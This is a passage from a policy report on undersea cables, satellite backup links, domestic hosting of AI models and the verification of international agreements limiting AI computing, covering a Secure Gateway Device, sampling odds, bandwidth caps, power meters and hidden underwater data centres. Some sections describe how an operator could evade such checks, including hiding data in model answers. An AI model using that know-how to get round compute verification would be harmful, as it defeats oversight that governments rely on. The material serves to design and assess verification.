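Meta's Project Waterworth is the largest of these. It will run more than 50,000 km and link the United States, Brazil, South Africa and India, among other places (LaForge, 2026, *Meta is building one of the world's biggest undersea cable networks*). Meta will own all of it and hasn't published the cost, which could exceed $10 billion according to press reports. Vocus, an Australian operator, is already seeking a role in the project and preparing a route east from Darwin (iTnews, *Vocus positions for role in Meta's Project Waterworth*).

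Governments mostly fund cable routes that companies would not build. In February 2026 the European Commission published a list of 13 "Cable Projects of European Interest", to be developed in stages over 15 years (EU Blue Economy Observatory (2026)). Most entries are stretches of sea where the EU wants more cables, and funding calls will determine who builds what. Their estimated cost totals about €10.2 billion, roughly what Meta may spend on its Waterworth cable.

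EU grants would cover a small part of that. BalticWind.EU puts the EU's cable budget for 2024–2027 at €533 million, or about €133 million a year, while the list would cost about €680 million a year. The grants attract many applicants. HaDEA's *CEF-Digital calls for smart cable systems and gateways closed* (2026) reports 59 proposals in the funding calls that ended in June.

The two Arctic routes account for €4.3 billion of the list. The Swedish Research Council's *EU highlights Polar Connect as a prioritised initiative* (2026) names Polar Connect as one of the 13 priorities, but nobody has yet agreed to build it. The Nordic and Korean research networks have signed a memorandum to cooperate on the proposal, according to Telecompaper's *NordUnet extends partnership with Kreonet to cover Polar Connect*. Evertiq's *Polar Connect ska göra Arktis till ett enormt sensorsystem* (2026) reports that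 a Swedish foundation will spend up to 70 million kronor on sensors that would let the cable detect earthquakes and seabed activity.

The EU has committed $119 million to the other Arctic route, for a cable between Greenland and Europe that would avoid US territory (Udinmwen, 2026, *EU backs new Arctic subsea cable linking Greenland directly to Europe*). The EU wants to continue the route to Asia through Canada, according to Euronews' *EU seeks secure Arctic link to Asia via Greenland and Canada* (2026). The commitment is less than a fifth of the estimated cost of the European part alone.

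The Thai plan is at an even earlier stage. On 14 September the US Trade and Development Agency said it would fund a study of a cable between the United States, Thailand and five other Southeast Asian countries. *U.S. funds feasibility study for Thai subsea cable* (Ang, 2026) reports that only one cable, the Asia-America Gateway of 2009, now connects the United States and Thailand, and that it often breaks down. The article's headline gives the new cable's cost as $14 billion, which is hard to believe for a system much shorter than Waterworth.

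### Do threats lead to new cables?

Porcellacchia and colleagues tested whether international danger itself leads companies and states to lay cables. For each corridor and year since 1850, they compared the kilometres of new cable with the number of military threats between states anywhere in the world, averaged over five years. They controlled for the corridor's expected traffic, its existing cable, world trade and long-run trends.

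Each additional threat somewhere in the world is associated with about 6% more new cable, and a large rise of one standard deviation with about 60% more. Threats from the dominant cable power (Britain before 1939, the United States since) are each associated with about 13% more. Commercial demand also matters, since a corridor with 10% more expected traffic gets 3–5% more new cable.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Every corridor has the same number of threats in a given year, so the 2,703 observations contain only one measure of world tension per year, and the five-year average makes neighbouring years nearly identical. The published margins of error are therefore probably too narrow. The researchers also measure cable in kilometres, so a cable that takes a long detour around a dangerous strait counts as more building than a direct one, even if it adds no more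 capacity.

After 1898, where countries laid cable mattered as much as how much they laid. Britain's rivals put a growing share of their new cable on routes that Britain dominated, so Britain could still reach Germany's new Atlantic lines in 1914. The United States, which had just acquired Hawaii, Guam and the Philippines, built new routes across the Pacific instead.

### Removing a chokepoint or moving it

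Several of the new routes replace one risky passage with another. Echo and Bifrost don't need repair permits from Beijing, but they depend on Indonesia, whose president and finance minister have talked about earning money from the country's position on the sea lanes, according to The Economist. Blue-Raman avoids Egypt's land crossing but still leaves the Red Sea through Bab al-Mandeb, near the territory the Houthis captured in September.

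The cable company FLAG is investing in a corridor from India through the Gulf and Iraq towards Frankfurt, its chief executive told Pham in *FLAG on building more resilient routes between India and Europe*. The corridor avoids the Red Sea, but it has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz unless it enters the Gulf states by land from the Omani side.

A second risky route is still worth having if the two risks are unrelated. Suppose a conflict closes the Red Sea in one year out of five and the Strait of Hormuz in one year out of ten. If the closures are independent, both happen in only one year out of fifty. But Iran supports the Houthis, so one war could close both, and a customer who had paid for both routes might lose them in the same week.

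Routes across the open Indian Ocean are a clearer improvement, because few ships anchor in deep water and no state controls most of the seabed. But open-ocean cables still meet at small islands. Google is making Christmas Island, an Australian territory, a hub between Australia and the Middle East, and Pacific cables increasingly meet at Guam, which would be an obvious target in a war between the United States and China.

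Demand also leads companies to lay new cables in waters that are already busy. Exa Infrastructure's new Atlantic cable, due in late 2029, will run from New Jersey to Somerset, according to Telecompaper's *Exa announces new transatlantic cable between New Jersey, Somerset*. New Jersey and Somerset are the two corridors that carry the most traffic in the Kiel model.

The largest cables concentrate traffic further. *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026) describes a Meta cable between the United States and France that will carry 1,000 Tbps from 2029 by putting two light paths in each fibre. That is twice as much as Anjana, Meta's most advanced Atlantic cable today. One such cable uses less material than two cables of Anjana's capacity, but an anchor that cuts it interrupts twice as much data as one that cuts Anjana.

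A new cable matters most for AI access when it gives a country without frontier models a second route to a country that hosts them. The Arctic cables would mainly connect Europe with Japan and South Korea, all of which host some of these models. East Africa hosts none, yet the EU list schedules the extension to East Africa, at about €218 million, for the last of three five-year stages. Waterworth will reach South Africa sooner, but Meta will decide whose data it carries.

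Small places along the route of someone else's cable can benefit from it. Marine Technology News' *New Google Transatlantic Cable Connects Portugal with the US* (2026) reports that Google's Nuvem cable, with a capacity of about 384 Tbps, runs through Bermuda and the Azores. Places that no big company wants to include on a route have to rely on public money. Teige's *Subsea Cable Drives Up Spending on Svalbard* (2026) reports that Norway is paying for Svalbard's new cable because too few commercial customers signed up.

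### What satellites can carry

SpaceX's Starlink network had a combined capacity of about 350 Tbps in 2024, and the company put it at about 450 Tbps in mid-2025. Anjana, one of the newest cables, has more capacity than the whole network had then. SpaceX has designed its next generation of satellites to send down about 1 Tbps each, ten times as much as the current ones, so a thousand of them would match the capacity of the Petal cable.

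The worldwide total is a poor guide to what one country could use. Taiwan would get at most a few hundred Gbps from Starlink, and without Starlink it had only about 2 Gbps in 2023. Satellites also cost much more per gigabyte than cables, partly because they last about five years, while a cable lasts 25 or more.

Starlink is absent from Taiwan for several reasons besides the dispute over local ownership. According to Porcellacchia and colleagues, SpaceX regards the island as a low priority because mobile networks already cover more than 99% of it. They add that SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, has acknowledged that Chinese officials told him not to offer the service in China, which in Beijing's view includes Taiwan. Taiwan's government has turned to two European-run satellite networks, OneWeb and SES. Its space agency is also developing communications satellites, but each one in low orbit would be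 in view for only minutes at a time, so a few could not provide continuous coverage.

OneWeb's satellites can't pass data to each other, so a country that has lost its cables needs a foreign ground station within view of the same satellite as its users. Starlink's satellites relay data to each other by laser and can bring it down much further away.

These links can't replace cables for ordinary internet use. An HD film takes about 5 Mbps, so 200 Gbps would serve 40,000 viewers, or fewer than one in 500 Taiwanese. The same capacity would serve 2.5 million people reading streamed AI answers. Even the 2 Gbps of 2023 could carry 21.6 terabytes in a day, enough for 216 million answers of 500 tokens, or about nine for each person in Taiwan.

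A government could serve many more people over the same satellite link by setting up a relay, a server in the country that collects people's questions and forwards them. Most of the 80 kbps that a streamed answer takes is packaging around each token. If the relay received each answer whole, it would download about 2 kilobytes of text, perhaps 4 with packaging, instead of 100. Users would wait about ten seconds and then see the whole answer at once, but 2 Gbps could serve about 625,000 people at a time instead of 25,000.

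Agents would do worse, because they send far more data than they receive and satellites have little upload capacity. A current Starlink satellite has only about a fourteenth as much capacity for uploads as for downloads. With 200 Gbps down and 14 Gbps up, about 44,000 agents could work at once if each resent its full context every ten seconds. Firms whose programmers depend on agents would need to move the agents to servers abroad, next to the model, before the cables failed.

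### What could stop a satellite link from working

The first obstacle is competition from other traffic, since the armed forces, banks and hospitals would want the same link. Without strict rules, a few people watching videos would fill it. Satellite operators, like cable owners, would struggle to pick out requests to AI models, because the requests are encrypted and AI services often share addresses with other websites. The relay would help here too, since operators would only have to give priority to one machine, but someone would still have to decide in advance who may use the relay.

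People also need dishes to reach the satellite. An ordinary Starlink dish receives 100–200 Mbps, so using 200 Gbps would take 1,000–2,000 dishes connected to mobile masts and exchanges across the island.

An attacker can jam satellite links by drowning out their signals with radio noise, which is a concern in a war but not after an earthquake or an anchor accident. Networks with thousands of moving satellites are harder to jam than a single satellite in a fixed position. In 2025 Chinese researchers simulated jamming Starlink over the whole of Taiwan and concluded that it would take about 1,000 to 2,000 airborne jammers, the South China Morning Post reported. Keeping that many in the air would be hard, but jamming Taipei alone would take far fewer. Clouds and heavy rain also weaken satellite signals.

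The satellite operator also has to agree to provide service. Musk refused in 2022 to extend Starlink's coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. The US government could presumably order SpaceX to stop serving a country, as it ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model. A state that replaces American-owned cables with an American satellite network is therefore protected against anchors and earthquakes but still exposed to US government orders. Contracts with two operators from different countries reduce this risk and would also have helped in July 2025, when a software failure took Starlink offline worldwide for two and a half hours.

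### Running models at home

In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) distinguishes legal control over AI, which comes from jurisdiction and ownership, from operational control, the practical ability to run the systems. A country can have either one without the other. Cruzes works for Ciena, which sells network equipment, but writes in a personal capacity.

The easiest way for a country to host frontier AI is to invite a foreign company to run its models in local data centres. The company brings the chips and staff, and the host country supplies land and electricity. The service keeps running after a cable loss only if login, routing and billing also work locally. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on a customer's own servers with no outside connection, which solves this for governments and large firms that can afford it. Google still owns the model and is still subject to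 American law.

State-backed computing gives a government more say over who uses the chips. India, for example, has arranged access to more than 38,000 AI chips, which it rents out at subsidised prices. Building such a reserve from nothing is slow. Cruzes notes that a power grid takes much longer to expand than chips take to install, and that AI racks now commonly draw more than 20–30 kilowatts, which generally requires liquid cooling.

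Training is far harder to host than inference because thousands of chips have to work in sync, so a country might be able to run good models long before it could train one.

A country could run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the gap is still a matter of months, and the strongest open models are Chinese. This lag makes little difference for summarising documents or answering a nurse's question. It matters more for long tasks such as fixing software, because each new generation of models has been able to work alone for much longer than the last.

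A stored copy also becomes outdated. If a ministry downloads an open model that is four months behind the frontier, and the cable breaks a year later, the ministry will be left with a model 16 months behind unless it has updated its copy. Updating is easy while the cable works, because a large open model takes up about 700 gigabytes, which a 1 Gbps line can download in about an hour and a half.

| Arrangement | After a cable loss | If the foreign supplier withdraws | What it still needs from abroad |
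|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company's local data centre | Works if login and routing are local | Stops | Models, updates, chips, the company's consent |
| Closed model on disconnected servers | Works | Loses updates, and perhaps the right to use it | Licence, updates, chips |
| State-backed computing with open models | Works | Keeps the models it has | New models, chips, spare parts |
| Open model on a few machines | Works | Keeps the models it has | New models, replacement machines |

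Licences differ even among open models. DeepSeek lets anyone use and change its main models, while Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU.

No country, except perhaps the United States and China, can soon stop depending on others for chips. American companies design most of them, Taiwan manufactures them, and the United States requires a licence to export advanced chips to dozens of countries. But a chip embargo works slowly because machines already in the country keep running for years, whereas a country can lose access to a model in a foreign data centre within hours.

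When cables are lost, a model hosted at home also can't look up information stored abroad. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and agents often depend on foreign software libraries and databases. A government that wants a useful reserve has to store this kind of material too, including medical guidelines, legal texts, maps and the code its engineers use. Storage is cheap, since English Wikipedia without pictures takes up only a few tens of gigabytes, but someone has to choose the material and keep it current.

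### A choice for a small island state

A hypothetical island state has 100,000 people, one cable, and an economy of $500 million a year, about the size of Tonga's. If the cable breaks once every ten years and each repair takes 38 days, as Tonga's did in 2022, the country can expect about 95 days without a cable over 25 years.

A second cable to a neighbour 1,000 km away would cost about $70 million, and a branch from a large cable 200 km offshore about $14 million, at the €60,000 per kilometre that the EU list assumes for Southeast Asia and the South Pacific. SpaceX has advertised a shared satellite station for communities at $1.25 million, plus $75,000 a month for each Gbps. For a reserve model, the government could buy four workstations for about $20,000 each and replace them every five years. Each could run gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI that fits on a single chip, and together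 they could serve a few hundred people, each asking a question every minute or so.

| Protection | Cost over 25 years | Time until ready | What works after a break | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second cable | $70 million | Three years or more | Everything | A disaster that breaks both cables |
| Branch from a passing cable | $14 million | When the main cable is finished | Everything | The main cable's owner and route |
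| 1 Gbps by satellite | $24 million | Weeks to months | Text, payments and calls, but little video | The operator's decisions and heavy demand |
| Open model on four workstations | $0.4 million | Weeks | AI for hospital and government staff | Everything else online |

These figures leave out maintenance and staff, which would raise all four. Spread over the 95 days, the second cable costs about $740,000 for each day of outage it prevents, or more than half of what the economy produces in a day. As insurance alone, that is too expensive unless an outage stops more than half of the country's output. The satellite link costs about $250,000 for each day of outage prevented, and the branch about $150,000. A second cable would also lower prices and add capacity in ordinary years, so a government might still want one, especially if a donor pays.

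The workstations are so cheap that the government should buy them whatever else it does. They can't connect a bank to its payment network, so the satellite link is the next priority. If the state reserved a tenth of the link's 1 Gbps for AI, 1,250 people could read streamed answers from a frontier model at once, and a relay would raise that to about 31,000.

The branch is the best value on the list, but the government has to approach the cable's owner while the route is still being planned, because engineers normally build the branching point into the main cable before they lay it. If no large cable is planned nearby, the government should get the satellite link and the workstations now and look for partners for a second cable.

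A country should also license a satellite internet operator before a cable breaks. In July 2024, after a cable fault cut off some of Tonga's outer islands, the government ordered Starlink to stop operating there because the company had no licence, and later allowed it to resume.

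## Can cables help verify agreements on AI computing power?

Governments that agree to limit frontier AI will want to verify that the other parties comply, without having to trust them. Most proposals for verification belong to compute governance, which regulates AI through the chips and data centres it needs, because these are physical and inspectors can count them. Undersea cables seem to offer a shortcut, because if much of the world's AI use has to pass through a few landing stations, inspectors could watch those stations instead of visiting every data centre.

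There is no agreement on AI computing power to verify yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, explored how far the two countries could verify each other's commitments. Neither government has published a limit on computing that inspectors could check.

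*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four questions: whether the operator trained its declared models and produced their answers in the way it claims, whether those models pass the agreed tests, whether known data centres do any undeclared work, and whether anyone has hidden data centres. Data on a cable can't show how a company trained a model or how the model scores on a safety test, so cables could help only with finding undeclared work and hidden data centres.

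### At the landing station

Neither inspectors at a landing station nor a cable's owner could pick out AI requests by reading them, because companies encrypt nearly all traffic. AI traffic is also too small to stand out from the films and backups in the same fibres. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, answering users at full speed, would send out at most 40 gigabytes a second, or 320 Gbps. That is less than 0.1% of the 384 Tbps that Google's Nuvem cable can carry. Most of the data centre's traffic would be the packaging around each token, and the text alone would come to about 6.4 Gbps, as much as 1,300 people streaming HD films.

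Training can be even less visible, since a company can train a model at one site without sending anything abroad. If it later sends a finished one-terabyte model overseas, this takes 80 seconds on a single 100 Gbps wavelength and looks like any other large encrypted transfer.

Monitoring cables would miss computing done for domestic customers. When a data centre in Virginia serves a user in Chicago, or one in Inner Mongolia serves a user in Shanghai, the data stays on land and never reaches a landing station. This would be a serious gap in verifying an agreement between the United States and China, because both run their own models for huge home markets. Either could double the computing it uses for its army, laboratories and domestic companies without visibly changing the traffic on its cables.

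Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that traffic volume alone doesn't reliably reveal training spread over many sites. Rahman expects chip registries, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be more useful.

Inspectors at a landing station could also spy. To measure AI traffic, they would need equipment that copies the light in the fibres, which would capture all other traffic too. The US government already tries to keep Chinese companies away from cable terminal equipment, so it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors attach devices in the same buildings. The Chinese government has similar reasons to keep American inspectors out of landing stations in China.

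A state can monitor the cables that land on its own shores without anyone's consent. Baker and colleagues class such interception as national intelligence, separate from cooperative checks. It is more adversarial than cooperative checks, and third countries can't easily confirm the findings. A government that accused a rival on the basis of intercepted traffic would have to either reveal how it got the evidence or ask others to take its word.

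### Licence filings and dedicated fibre

Reviewing cable filings is less intrusive than tapping cables. An American licence application lists a cable's owners and landing points, and a new cable takes years to build, so filings give early notice. If a company applied to land a private cable on a remote coast where its government had declared no data centre, inspectors would have a reason to ask what the cable is for.

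The answer would often be innocent, because private cables carry video and backups as well as AI traffic. A filing also describes what a cable could carry but gives little indication of how the owner will use it. A company that leases fibre in an existing cable may not need a new licence.

Dedicated fibre between AI campuses on land may be a better clue. Rahman cites a scenario in which 4,800 km of fibre joins 23 large data centres drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Building that much fibre, about 200 km per site, would leave permits, contracts and trenches. Inspectors could use the fibre to work out which sites belong together, which would matter if an agreement limited the computing behind one project instead of the size of one building. They would hardly need it to find the sites, since 10 gigawatts is ten times the power of Stargate UAE.

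Fibre routes and filings would therefore be most useful for cross-checking a state's declarations. A discrepancy can prompt further questions but isn't enough to establish a violation.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The data centre's own link to the outside is a better place to look, because a single operator controls what passes through it and can be asked to account for it later. Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device for this link and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It is meant to check whether a known data centre does undeclared work.

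The device sits just behind the equipment that decrypts incoming requests, so every request to the chips and every answer from them passes through it. It overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.

The device then calculates a short string called a hash from the contents. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash. The inspector stores the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

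Later the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks for the matching data. The operator sends it to a secure facility, so the inspector never reads the conversations. The facility runs the declared model on the same requests and recalculates the hashes. If they match, the inspector can be confident that the data centre did that work.

One hash may cover parts of several answers. In an example by Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To account for that hash, the operator has to produce both requests and both answers.

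Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. Each side commits to a random number before it sees the other's, and the device combines the two to overwrite the packet headers.

The design also has to stop the inspector from guessing the contents. If a hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the inspector could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

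### How many records the inspector has to check

If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a fraction p of the operator's records is false, a single check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and k checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. If the operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks all miss with probability 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of catching the operator.

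| Share of false records | 300 checks | 3,200 checks | 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

An inspector needs the same 3,200 checks whether a data centre produces millions of records or trillions, because the formula doesn't include the total number of records. If the operator misreports a tenth as often, the inspector needs ten times as many checks.

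The formula assumes that honest records always match, but with AI they may not. Chips can round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group calculations, so the same model can answer the same request slightly differently. If one honest record in a thousand failed to match for this reason, 3,200 checks on an honest operator would produce about three mismatches that the inspector couldn't easily tell from cheating.

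A match also proves only that the operator did the declared work. To rule out secret work, the inspector has to work out how much of the chips' time the declared work used. If it used nearly all of it, little was left for anything else. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the device can't directly stop secret computing inside the building, but it is meant to make the results hard to take out.

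### What the device would cost and what it leaves unsolved

Storage is the main running cost that Cankaya and colleagues estimate. At 40 gigabytes a second, the operator of a 100,000-chip data centre would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of records a year. That would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes. At about €500 each, the drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate leaves out the servers that hold the drives and any backup copy, but it is deliberately high, since an operator could compress the data or avoid storing the same packaging for every token.

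Storing a year of conversations also creates a privacy problem, because a thief or a court could obtain them. Cankaya and colleagues count stored data as a financial cost. Baker and colleagues note that keeping users' data for verification raises confidentiality concerns, and they suggest ways to limit them.

A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, and the parts would cost less than the salaries. Nobody has tested a complete device yet. A software simulation handled about 39 Mbps, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 Gbps, about 2,500 times as much. Faster hardware exists for the separate parts. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses dozens of comparable network taps to monitor trading.

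The biggest unsolved problem is that a dishonest operator could hide information in the model's answers. The checks have to tolerate small differences, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. For 200,000 chips at full output, this adds up to 40 Mbps, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage and remove the mismatches that occur even when the operator is honest. DeepSeek published software in 2026 that does this at scale, apparently with little loss of speed.

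Inspectors would also have to monitor the building, because the hashes would prove little if the site had any connection that bypassed the device. Cankaya and colleagues designed the scheme for data centres that answer text requests from outside customers, and it doesn't limit what an operator could hide in incoming data.

The same device would fail at a landing station. A cable's owner carries encrypted data for thousands of senders and doesn't hold the readable version, so nobody there could produce the data behind a hash. The owner also lacks the models needed to repeat the work.

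### Limits and meters inside the data centre

Baker and colleagues suggest placing network taps inside the site, on the links between servers or individual chips. These would reveal much more about what the chips are doing, but they would also produce far more data. A single tap between servers might capture 100 gigabytes a second, which is more than twice the outgoing traffic of the whole 100,000-chip site and would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Inspectors would have to record random samples, and nobody has worked out how to tell from those samples whether the chips ran only the declared work.

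*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting connections between chips instead of recording them. Inspectors would let chips communicate quickly within a group of 128 but only very slowly with other groups. The groups could still answer text requests but would be very inefficient at training a large model together.

Scher and Thiergart's example uses Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each group of chips sends the others a correction for every parameter about every six seconds, which takes 131 gigabytes a second. When the same group answers users, it needs at most 85 kilobytes a second for tokens, about 1.5 million times less. They allow for newer methods cutting training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes a second. They then suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, or 1 Mbps,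 which is enough for the tokens but about a hundredth of what the training would need.

At that speed, loading the model onto the chips would take about 75 days. Operators would therefore need a switch that opens a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours, in view of the inspectors' cameras. The limit would also block most image and video generation and leave no bandwidth for the packaging that chat services add to each token. With packaging, a group generating 8,000 tokens a second at 200 bytes each would need nearly 13 Mbps, so a server outside the group would have to add it.

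Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have such limits ready in under two years. Inspectors could check them without seeing any code or data, but would have to keep revising the limits as training methods improve. A government that left the agreement could also remove them quickly.

Inspectors could use power meters to infer what kind of work the chips are doing. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and lighter communication, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users produces a more irregular pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter covering the whole site. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

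A 1% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance, since an honest site would set off about three alarms over the 288 five-minute periods in a day. Over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise tested. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger it. The evidence also comes from simulations, but measurements on real chips have begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200. One chip is much easier to measure than a data centre, where thousands of machines share a meter.

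### The six layers

Baker and colleagues combine such measures into six layers, each of which could reveal a violation if the others failed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Role of undersea cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own work for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the chips' maker | None |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | None |
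| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work explains the activity | Large margins of error | None |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Slight, since cable staff rarely know what data is for |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly | Slight, for the same reason |
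| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and interception | Hard for other countries to confirm | Interception of cable traffic is one method of several |

The verification layers that rely on people are ready soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might have noticed a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI does more of the work and companies need fewer people.

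The technical layers will take longer. Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware measures in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty would need most are the least ready. For example, meters built into chips to count their calculations could take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become common enough. Rough power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records are available now.

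### Underwater data centres

Undersea cables could directly help inspectors find a data centre hidden on the seabed. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander now operates commercial capsules off Hainan. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* whether a state could hide a training cluster equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips underwater.

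They concluded that an underwater cluster of 100,000 chips is possible but very impractical. It would need 150–200 megawatts, which means about 75–100 capsules, each with more power than any independently verified underwater data centre. Maintenance is the bigger obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. On land, a technician can replace a cable or reseat a connector, but today's underwater capsules have to come to the surface for repairs.

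An underwater site also needs at least one cable from shore that carries both data and power. An ordinary telecoms cable carries only enough electricity for its repeaters, so a heavy power cable is stronger evidence of such a site. Teague and colleagues estimate that perhaps 20–30 of the world's cable ships can lay power cables. A few known companies operate the ships, which broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find a ship that stops broadcasting. Satellites can also watch the few shipyards able to build the capsules.

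Inspectors are therefore most likely to detect the site during construction. Once it is running, its heat and sound are hard to detect from a distance, though repeated visits by repair ships might reveal it. Inspectors would miss a cable laid before the agreement began, and they might mistake a new one for ordinary offshore work.

Teague and colleagues think a state that wanted to cheat would find it easier to hide computing on land, where technicians can reach the machines and no cable ship is needed. Watching the cable fleet would therefore guard against an unlikely form of cheating. Of the other proposals, only interception by intelligence agencies and the occasional clue from a licence filing depend on undersea cables. The gateway device, bandwidth limits and power meters would work just as well in a landlocked country.
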